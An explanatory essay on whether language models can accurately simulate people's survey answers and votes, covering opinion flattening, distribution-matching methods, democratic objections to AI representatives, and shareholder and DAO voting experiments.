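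Raters mostly judge the quality of answers and seldom policy questions, such as whether a street should close, so the effect of their ratings on simulated votes has to be measured. Ziaei (2026) measured it in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* using Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy answered World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, each described in about 60 words. Ziaei compared the standard deviation of each copy's answers with that of the respondents' own answers.

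| Stage of training | Spread, as a share of the human spread |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 122% |
| After imitating example answers | 59% |
| After preference training | 64% |
| Final version | 60% |

Tulu 3 lost most of its variety before preference training, which restored a little of it. Part of the drop may be due to the prompt, because the first version of the model received plain text and the others received a chat. According to the review by Skobelev and colleagues, the stage that removes the most variety differs between model families. The formula describes a real mechanism, but it can't be the main explanation for the loss in Tulu 3.

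The first version's answers varied more than people's, but the extra variety wasn't useful either. That version matched individual respondents only 50.3 per cent of the time, against 51.2 per cent after the next stage.

### Descriptions written by outsiders

When a prompt names a group, a model must rely on text that mentions the group, and outsiders may have written much of it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, tested whether simulated members of a group sound more like its real members or like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5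 and two small open models, and collected 100 free-text answers for each identity from each model.

Comparing the answers of four models on six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, the figures were 15, 27 and 32 respectively. The models were also closer to outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and Generation Z. The effect didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword it positively.

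When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that its views were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". It treated blindness as the source of the person's opinion on immigration. A council that simulated its blind residents this way would learn little about what they want, because the answers would be largely about blindness.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people rarely state their own identity when they write, so text that names a group is often written by people outside it. They didn't examine the training data, so this remains a hypothesis, but one test supports it. Authors' names do appear next to their writing, and when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", the answers generally moved closer to those of real Black participants. There were exceptions, and using names helped less for White identities.

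The models also flattened groups, meaning that their answers varied less than those of real members. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five positions on a scale. In answers about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while one participant explained that they use both "he" and "they". The count of positions may exaggerate the difference, because people placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But measures based on the wording and meaning of the answers also showed less variety in nearly every case. When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, it produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

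Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the way models learn, which they say rewards the likelier text. That part of the argument is weak. If 60 per cent of people say yes and a model gives yes a probability of q, the average training loss is

−0.6 · ln q − 0.4 · ln(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q is 0.6, so it penalises a model that exaggerates the majority. Training with this loss can still make a group's views look too uniform if the training text is one-sided, or if the model hasn't learned how opinions differ within the group. This flattening is well documented, but the explanation is not established.

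### Stating a split and sampling from it

A model may contain better information about a group's disagreements than its simulated answers show. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model assigned to "H" should have matched the chance in the prompt, but it was often far off. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the chances.

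They then had five models estimate how groups such as Democrats or women had answered surveys about politics, values and books. The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match:

½ · Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) is the share of people who gave answer a and q(a) is the model's share. Turning 60 to 40 into 92 to 8 gives an error of 0.32.

| | States the percentages | Writes 30 answers | Probabilities of the answer letters |
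|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The letter probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same share, which has an error of 0.363. Many earlier studies, including Santurkar and colleagues', used those probabilities and may have underestimated the models' knowledge. When the models wrote out 30 answers, the error was 9 to 44 per cent higher than when they stated the percentages. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

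Adjusting the temperature cut GPT-4's error on the letter probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, but cut Llama 3's only to 0.469. GPT-4's probabilities seem to have followed a roughly correct pattern but exaggerated it, and a higher temperature can undo the exaggeration. Llama 3's pattern was probably wrong in other ways too.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) tested newer models and found that most general-purpose ones were still more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers one at a time. Models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating a distribution.

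A city could therefore ask a chatbot for the percentages and have an ordinary program draw the ballots, but the percentages would still be rough. On the surveys about American opinion and books, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for ordinary people's guesses. Meister and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since nobody would replace a survey with guesses about what other people think.

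Stereotypes also distort the estimates. When asked how likely they were to read a given book, simulated Democrats answered "very likely" 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. Giving the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced that error, which suggests that the models lacked information about the group as well as a good way to express it.

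### Training on survey distributions

One remedy is to train a model on the spread of answers itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from Pew Research polls and the answers of 22 groups of Americans. This supplies the link between a group and its own opinions that ordinary text mostly lacks. For each question and group, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

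D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

where p is the group's distribution and q is the model's. With a real split of 60 to 40, the divergence is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.39 for a model at 92 to 8. It is infinite for a model at 100 to 0, so the model can't do well by leaving out a view that people hold.

The researchers tested four open models on Pew questions about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows the earth mover's distance for the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

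| | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that the distance between the models' answers and people's real answers to the Pew questions fell by 32 to 46 per cent, though their published averages for the four models give 32 to 40. The improvement is substantial on either range and carries over to new questions, but the models' answers are still about three times as far from the real answers as those of another sample of people would be.

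Fine-tuning also improves predictions for groups that were not in the training data. In the smallest model, it closed 47 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and the human sample for groups in the training data, and 45 per cent for age groups that were not. The model had learned more than what Americans think on average, because its predictions were closest to a group's answers when the prompt named that group or one with a similar level of education. The untrained model did not show this pattern.

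Adding training data brings diminishing returns. A quarter of the data gave roughly three quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of the smaller models to a distance of 0.07. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also found that training on one topic improved the match on nearly all the others, probably because opinions on religion, politics and gender are related.

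Training a model on individual people's answers can make it more accurate but reduce the variety of its answers. Ziaei further trained Tulu 3 on 15 World Values Survey questions, rewarding it for preferring a respondent's real answer to one from somebody with a different background. On six new questions, its accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, and the distance between its answers and the human distribution fell from 0.69 to 0.55. But the spread of its answers shrank from 64 to 50 per cent of the human spread. The figure was 11 per cent for Nigeria and at least 70 per cent for Western countries.

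Part of the gain in accuracy came from moving towards the majority. Always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country would have scored 63.2 per cent, with no variety. Drawing answers at random at a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7 per cent of them and didn't restore the variety, so the probabilities themselves had become lopsided. Replacing some answers with those of an untrained model raised the spread from 51 to 62 per cent in a separate test, and to 36 per cent in Nigeria.

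Skobelev and colleagues argue that fine-tuning need not have this effect. They measure variety by the chance that two answers drawn independently are the same:

C(p) = Σₐ p(a)²

For a split of 60 to 40 this is 0.52, and for 92 to 8 it is 0.85. They prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D(p ‖ q)

so if training brings the divergence close to zero, the model's variety has to approach the human level. In their tests on three large surveys, three of four small models began with too little variety. With enough examples of people's answers, all four came close to the right amount.

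The two findings are compatible. The theorem applies to a model that has learned the distribution of answers. Ziaei's most accurate model instead learned to prefer one answer over another, which, like preference training, can make the more common answer more dominant than it is among people. Ziaei also trained a smaller model to imitate people's answers, and it kept 68 per cent of the spread. But that test always used the model's most likely answer, which would reduce the spread even if the model had learned the distribution perfectly.

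The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, or guarantee that the divergence will be small for a question or group missing from the data. A model can also reproduce the right amount of variety but the wrong opinions, since C is the same for a split of 40 to 60 as for one of 60 to 40.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised the average variance of simulated answers across 22 questions from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 in the real answers. But the simulated and real distributions differed significantly on at least 21 of the questions, compared with 20 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did not improve how well the models ranked the questions by average answer.

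### Adding variety from outside the model

CrowdLLM leaves the language model unchanged and adds variety with a second, much smaller network. Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdLLM*, have the language model produce one reference answer to a question. The small network takes the question and a person's profile and draws a random adjustment, which stands for how that person's beliefs differ from the reference. In simplified form, the answer of simulated person i is

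ỹᵢ = y_ref + δ(x, vᵢ) + εᵢ

where y_ref is the reference answer, δ is the adjustment for question x and profile vᵢ, and εᵢ is noise. Training reduces the difference between each simulated answer and the real person's answer, and also keeps the adjustments close to a standard random distribution so that the network can draw new ones.

In one test, the researchers used the 180 student ballots from the Zurich budget experiment. They trained the network on 80 per cent of the ballots and compared its vote totals with those of the remaining 20 per cent. The language model was Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.

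| | Average error in votes per project | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballots | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Gemma 3, no persona | 11.92 | 9.00 |
| Gemma 3, personas | 10.00 | 6.50 |
| Small network alone | 11.67 | 7.67 |
| CrowdLLM | 4.00 | 1.67 |

CrowdLLM was by far the closest, but the comparison was weak, since even random ballots beat the personas. CrowdLLM also had a large advantage, because its 144 training ballots covered the same 24 projects as the 36 test ballots. A city with those training ballots could estimate the test totals by scaling down the training totals. By a rough calculation, this estimate would be off by only about two votes per project, half of CrowdLLM's error. Lin and colleagues don't report this baseline.

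The Zurich test therefore shows that CrowdLLM can imitate new voters on familiar projects, but it doesn't show whether CrowdLLM can predict votes on new projects. The tests on Amazon reviews are stronger evidence because the researchers held out a fifth of the products. CrowdLLM's distance from the real ratings was 0.04 for beauty products and 0.05 for musical instruments, against 0.09 and 0.14 for personas. The small network alone scored 0.06 and 0.07, so most of the improvement in the spread didn't require the language model. Combining the two mattered more for the average ratings, where the error fell from 0.88 to 0.21 for beauty products and from 0.47 to 0.22 for instruments.

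Lin and colleagues also prove that greater diversity lowers the error of the group's average answer if everything else stays the same, but other things usually change too. Suppose the true average rating is 50 and two simulated people both say 60. If one now says 50 and the other 70, the group is more diverse but its average is still 60, because the average squared error of the individual answers has risen by exactly as much as the diversity. Greater diversity improves the group's average only when it moves that average closer to the true value.

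### The right totals and the wrong people

A program can match the distribution of votes perfectly and still assign votes to the wrong people, as Model C did in the street vote. Drawing votes at random also assigns some to the wrong people. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a street closed, and a program fills in each resident's ballot at random, with a 60 per cent chance of yes. About 24 of the 60 supporters will get a no, and about 24 of the 40 opponents will get a yes. Only about 52 ballots will match their owners' views, compared with 60 if everyone got a yes. Without information that separates supporters from opponents, restoring the variety makes individual ballots less accurate.

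Training a model on the opinions of separate groups reduces the loss of variety but doesn't remove it. A model can match the opinions of women and of Republicans and still be wrong about Republican women. Suh and colleagues list such combinations as an open question.

The same problem arises when people answer several questions. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a swimming pool and 50 want a library. The number who want both could be anywhere from 10 to 50, and a model can match both totals without getting the overlap right. Under the plain version of equal shares, the overlap can decide the result. Suppose each resident has 1 unit of money, the pool costs 60 units and the library costs 40. The pool's supporters spend everything they have. If the overlap is 10, the other 40 library supporters can still pay for the library, but if it is 50, no library supporter has any money left and the library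 is not funded.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) tests a method that generates a person's answers in sequence, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. The method reproduced the links between answers better than training on single questions did, but it usually matched the distribution of answers to each question less well.

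## Whether an accurate model may vote for someone

Suppose a better model had none of these problems and predicted every resident's ballot correctly, including the combination of projects each person would choose. A city could then count the predictions instead of holding a vote. The same projects would win, and residents would not have to fill in ballots.

The main argument against letting an accurate model vote for someone is that a vote gives authorisation as well as information. When Elena votes for a swimming pool, she tells the city what she wants and uses her own power to help authorise the spending. The city needs that authorisation from its residents, and a forecast of their votes provides only the information. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, and a bank that correctly predicts that a customer will want a loan can't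 sign the contract for her.

Elena can change her mind until she submits her ballot, and after that she is responsible for her choice. Because the ballot is secret, she doesn't have to explain her vote, but she can't claim that somebody else made the choice. If a model votes for her and the pool goes badly over budget, she can truthfully say that she didn't choose the pool.

It is unclear what a perfect forecast would be for people who don't vote. The correct forecast for an abstainer is an empty ballot. The city wants to know how she would vote if she did, but that may depend on what persuades her to take part. She might choose differently after hearing a neighbour's argument about traffic than after getting a reminder in the post. Other people abstain on purpose, because they object to the whole list or think that only swimmers should decide about a pool, and a ballot cast in their name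 would overrule that choice.

Someone who asks a model to vote for her, by contrast, has given it permission, as people do when they appoint a proxy. It then matters exactly what she has permitted and whether she can withdraw that permission.

### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali also set accuracy aside and judge AI representatives by six values that democracy serves. Three matter in themselves. Equality means that every citizen has the same right to contribute to decisions. Authorisation means that people who exercise power get it from the citizens and answer to them. Participation means taking part in public life, which some philosophers consider part of living well. The other three concern results. Conciliation gives losers a reason to accept defeat and opponents a reason to compromise. Transformation happens when people change their views by dealing with one another. Collective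 intelligence is the ability of many people to decide better than a few.

Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent their voters badly, that a good model might represent them more faithfully, and that the experiment is worth running. They still think AI political representatives are probably a bad idea.

One of their reasons is that the losing side can't inspect how a language model reached its result, and so has little reason to accept it. This is a good argument against letting a model decide the outcome itself. It is weaker against letting a model fill in ballots, because officials can count those by a majority rule that everyone understands. But the losers could still dispute the ballots. If a model filled in 3,000 ballots and the margin was 200, the only way to prove the model right would be to ask those 3,000 people, which amounts to holding the vote.

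Lazar and Manuali also point out that people don't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent. Since abstainers don't develop it by staying at home either, the loss would come from people who vote now and would let an AI agent vote for them instead.

Representatives built from a survey treat people's preferences as fixed. Repeating the survey would partly solve this, but people would still not change their minds through meeting those who disagree with them, a process Lazar and Manuali value for its own sake. People who fill in an ordinary ballot alone at home miss this process too, so the objection supports adding discussion to any vote, with or without AI.

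Condorcet's jury theorem is a classic argument for collective intelligence. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to get the right answer. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If one judgment by a model determined all 101 votes, the majority would be right only as often as the model. Lazar and Manuali doubt that models would be as diverse as the people they represent. A perfect forecast would avoid this problem by preserving each person's judgment, but it would still lose what people contribute besides their votes, such as new proposals and facts that come out when rivals argue.

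For these reasons, Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of the formal public sphere, where institutions make binding decisions. A procedure for settling conflicts between people with opposed interests has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think a majority vote with protections for minorities and basic rights meets these conditions and language models don't.

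Lazar and Manuali see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and form opinions. A model could translate a proposal for someone who struggles with the national language, explain it in simpler words, or help filter a social media feed. They don't trust today's models with these tasks, but they expect developers can train and test models for them. A mistake there also does less damage, since people can still hear the other side before they vote.

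They acknowledge that the boundary isn't sharp. An assistant that explains a ballot and suggests how to fill it in belongs on the informal side. If its owner accepts every suggestion with a tap, the assistant differs from an AI representative only because she could have refused them.

### Shares that somebody else already votes

The case for AI representatives is stronger where someone else votes for a person who stays silent. When someone owns shares through a mutual fund, for example, the fund's manager votes them, usually without knowing much about what the investor wants. When a resident of Aarau doesn't vote, however, nobody else uses her ballot. AI ballots may restore some of the influence that abstainers lose, but abstainers haven't asked for that.

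Some fund managers let investors choose from a few ready-made voting policies, such as one that favours environmental proposals or one based on a religion. The investor has to accept the whole policy, as a voter does with a party programme. One proposal is an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would discuss the issues and write guidelines for the manager. Its members would have time to learn and to hear other views, but millions of other investors would have no part in it.

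Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. The investor would state general views and specific policy preferences when joining, explain them in her own words, and update them later. The fund would then weight the model's estimate of each person's support by the money that person has invested:

S = Σᵢ (sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ) · P(yᵢₖ = 1 | xᵢ, pₖ)

where sᵢ is investor i's stake and the last term is the probability of support introduced earlier. Suppose three investors have put in 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 dollars, and their probabilities of support are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. The estimated support is 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.08, or 59 per cent. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, the largest investor counts as a no and support falls to 40 per cent. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority would vote yes by one method and no by the other, even if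 every probability were exactly right. Investors would therefore have to agree to the counting method as well as to the model.

Fulay and colleagues report no test of this system. They suggest first comparing its predictions with investors' real votes, then running pilots with fund managers.

They recognise that people who leave decisions to AI may gradually lose understanding and influence. They reply that small investors now have so little influence that an AI representative could increase it, and that the representative's explanations might interest them in more of the votes. That is plausible for someone who has never voted, but only a pilot could show whether she would read the explanations.

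Shareholder voting also avoids some of the problems of an election. Votes already depend on money, so they don't treat people equally to begin with, and a dissatisfied investor can sell her shares more easily than a resident can leave a city whose budget she dislikes. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that equality and authorisation matter much more when the state can force people to comply. A successful trial with shareholders would therefore only weakly support using AI representatives in elections.

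Fulay and colleagues hope that models will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. The model would then act as a trustee. An investor can tell when the model gets her present opinion wrong, but she can't easily check its prediction of what she would think after a month of study. Fulay and colleagues suggest showing her the reasoned conclusion so that she can accept or reject it.

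### Permission and the right to withdraw it

Under American rules, permission to vote someone's shares, called a proxy, normally covers only the next meeting, as the law firm Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) explains. In September 2025, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, allowed Exxon Mobil to let small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. Exxon argued that this respected the one-meeting limit because shareholders could always override the instruction by voting in the usual way, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program*. Shareholders who join can also leave at no cost. Mondaq's *Exxon Mobil Introduces Investor Voting Program to Increase Retail Participation* adds that they receive a yearly reminder of their choice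 and the full voting materials for each meeting.

Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that Goldman Sachs and Tesla received similar letters in September 2026. Other companies may copy Tesla's programme. Companies hope to raise turnout, which is about 30 per cent among individual investors and 77 per cent among institutions. Shareholders made little use of such programmes in the 2026 season.

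These programmes, which use no language model, show what clear consent requires. A shareholder who joins knows how the company will cast her votes, whereas someone who appoints an AI representative agrees to a method without knowing the votes it will produce, so the right to override matters more. James McRitchie, an activist investor, would prefer standing instructions based on people's own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. Such instructions would be more personal than following the board and easier to predict than a model.

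An investor can override a vote only if they hear about it in time. Fulay and colleagues want investors to get real-time updates that give each decision and the reasons for it, and to be able to correct the model's misunderstandings. A correction made after a vote helps only with later ones, but with updates before every vote, an investor may get hundreds a year, and people who ignore ballots will probably ignore those too. Fulay and colleagues suggest highlighting unexpected decisions and any proposals that touch on the investor's main values. The reasons also need checking, because a model can give a sensible reason that had no effect on its choice, as the Zurich ballots suggest.

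People sometimes approve a model's account of their views. Lazar and Manuali discuss an experiment in which 84 per cent of participants said that a statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be harder to satisfy if something important depended on the statement.

The law also has to settle who is responsible for a wrong vote. Fund managers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest, but Fulay and colleagues say it is unclear how such duties apply when an AI system votes. In December, the SEC (2026) published guidance on what managers and clients may agree to. They can agree that the manager will abstain, pass the decision to investors, or copy the votes of the other shareholders, which is known as mirror voting. All these arrangements require full disclosure and the client's informed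 consent, according to National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers*.

Mirror voting is therefore another option besides using a model, relying on a manager's own judgment or not voting. It needs no information about the investor, although it multiplies the influence of whoever already votes. An AI representative would have to represent her better than mirror voting does to justify its cost and the data it needs.

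### Private data and shared suppliers

To represent someone accurately, a model needs a detailed file on her, and a long interview about her views may also reveal her politics, religion or health. The file also links her name to her choice, which a secret ballot keeps separate. The proposal's safeguards mainly concern explaining and correcting votes, rather than privacy. Keeping the file and the model on her own device would reduce the risk, though whoever receives the vote could still learn something from it.

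Anyone with a stake in the result of a vote could tailor the texts a model reads, even though Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible". Independent people would therefore have to check those texts and test the model before it votes.

If many investors use the same supplier, one change to its model can change all their votes. Proxy advisers, firms that recommend how fund managers should vote, already have similar influence. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, SEC official Daly (2026) describes them as a small oligopoly whose recommendations can effectively become rules for a whole industry. Fulay and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when many automated trading programs reacted alike and worsened a market fall. They propose common technical standards that would let investors choose among different models and let outsiders audit the votes.

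Choosing between models helps only if the models differ. Kekst CNC's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* examined contested board elections from 2023 to 2025 and found that language models favoured activist investors over existing boards more often than the two largest proxy advisers had. Kekst CNC is a communications consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If it is right, switching from one popular model to another might change few votes.

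### Pilots, products and proposals

The clearest case of AI agents with real voting power comes from Arbitrum, a blockchain network governed by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Members of a DAO vote with digital tokens on matters such as spending and software changes, and often fewer than 10 per cent of eligible members take part.

In September 2024, Arbitrum's members lent 7 million tokens from their treasury to a project called Event Horizon for one year. The tokens were meant to give a vote to people who had something to contribute but too little money to buy influence. Event Horizon's *The mission* explains that the project then turned to AI agents because, after dozens of calls with users, the team concluded that people cared about the decisions but didn't have time to read proposals, follow arguments and vote. In a forum thread called *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, the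 team said nearly all the AI voting features under discussion were already live.

The members had never approved this change. In May 2025, L2BEAT, a group that votes in the DAO, proposed that the members either ratify it with the same voting power, ratify it with much less, or end the project. Event Horizon's pool was then the 19th largest delegate. The members chose to cut the pool to 100,000 tokens, and 6.9 million tokens went back to the treasury. Slightly more than 3 per cent of the eligible tokens were voted. *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records several voters' reasons. One wrote that such a large change "warrants a fresh consent check" and complained that the project had shown few results and had no clear targets. Others wanted the experiment to continue at a size that couldn't swing a close vote. Event Horizon supported the reduction as a transitional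 step.

This dispute was mostly about authorisation. The agents were using tokens that belonged to the whole DAO, so a user's permission wasn't enough. The lenders had agreed to support human voters, so even an agent that predicted its user perfectly would have gone beyond that agreement.

Other examples are less well documented. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) mentions UOMI Network, where agents vote on behalf of token holders under preset rules. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes Ailve DAO, an attempt to have one AI agent manage proposals, control the voting results and pay out the money, which goes far beyond representing a member. The paper also warns that agents may miss changes outside the organisation, and that owners who trust them too much may miss them too. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that no current DAO limits the share of voting power that AI agents can hold.

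Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and reported strong agreement with the human results. The agent chose whatever it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. It cast no real votes and represented no particular member. It was also given information on how the voting had developed and how prices had moved in the three days before and after, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

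Personal voting agents for DAO members in general are still only a proposal. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested in February 2026 that members train such agents on their own past actions. BeTrueCore promotes a rival system in which people cast their own votes with cryptographic protection. It agrees with Buterin that turnout is low, power is concentrated and people may hide their real preferences under social pressure.

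Large investors already use AI to advise the people who cast their shareholder votes. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan's asset management arm replaced outside proxy advisers for American companies with Proxy IQ, its own AI tool. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* reports that the tool analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings to guide portfolio managers. The tool doesn't predict what individual clients want. The same month, Daly, an SEC official, said investment advisers could use AI for voting decisions but shouldn't let it replace human judgment, according to NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes*.

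### Whether people would accept it

Voters have shown little enthusiasm for AI candidates. Gudiño-Rosero lists projects in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan that attracted press coverage but few votes. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections, and the candidate received only 516 votes in 2022. These results are weak evidence about personal agents, because one AI politician would govern everyone, whereas each citizen would control her own agent. Gudiño-Rosero thinks many citizens would give AI some civic power.

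Surveys have mostly asked about related questions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) asked people in two waves how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make various decisions, and found lower acceptance in the second. But someone might reject an AI system that makes decisions about her and still want one that votes as she tells it to. She might also accept an agent for her fund's shareholder votes but refuse one for a national election. To find out, a survey would have to ask about each kind of vote separately, and tell people how often the agent gets a vote wrong and whether they could stop it in time.
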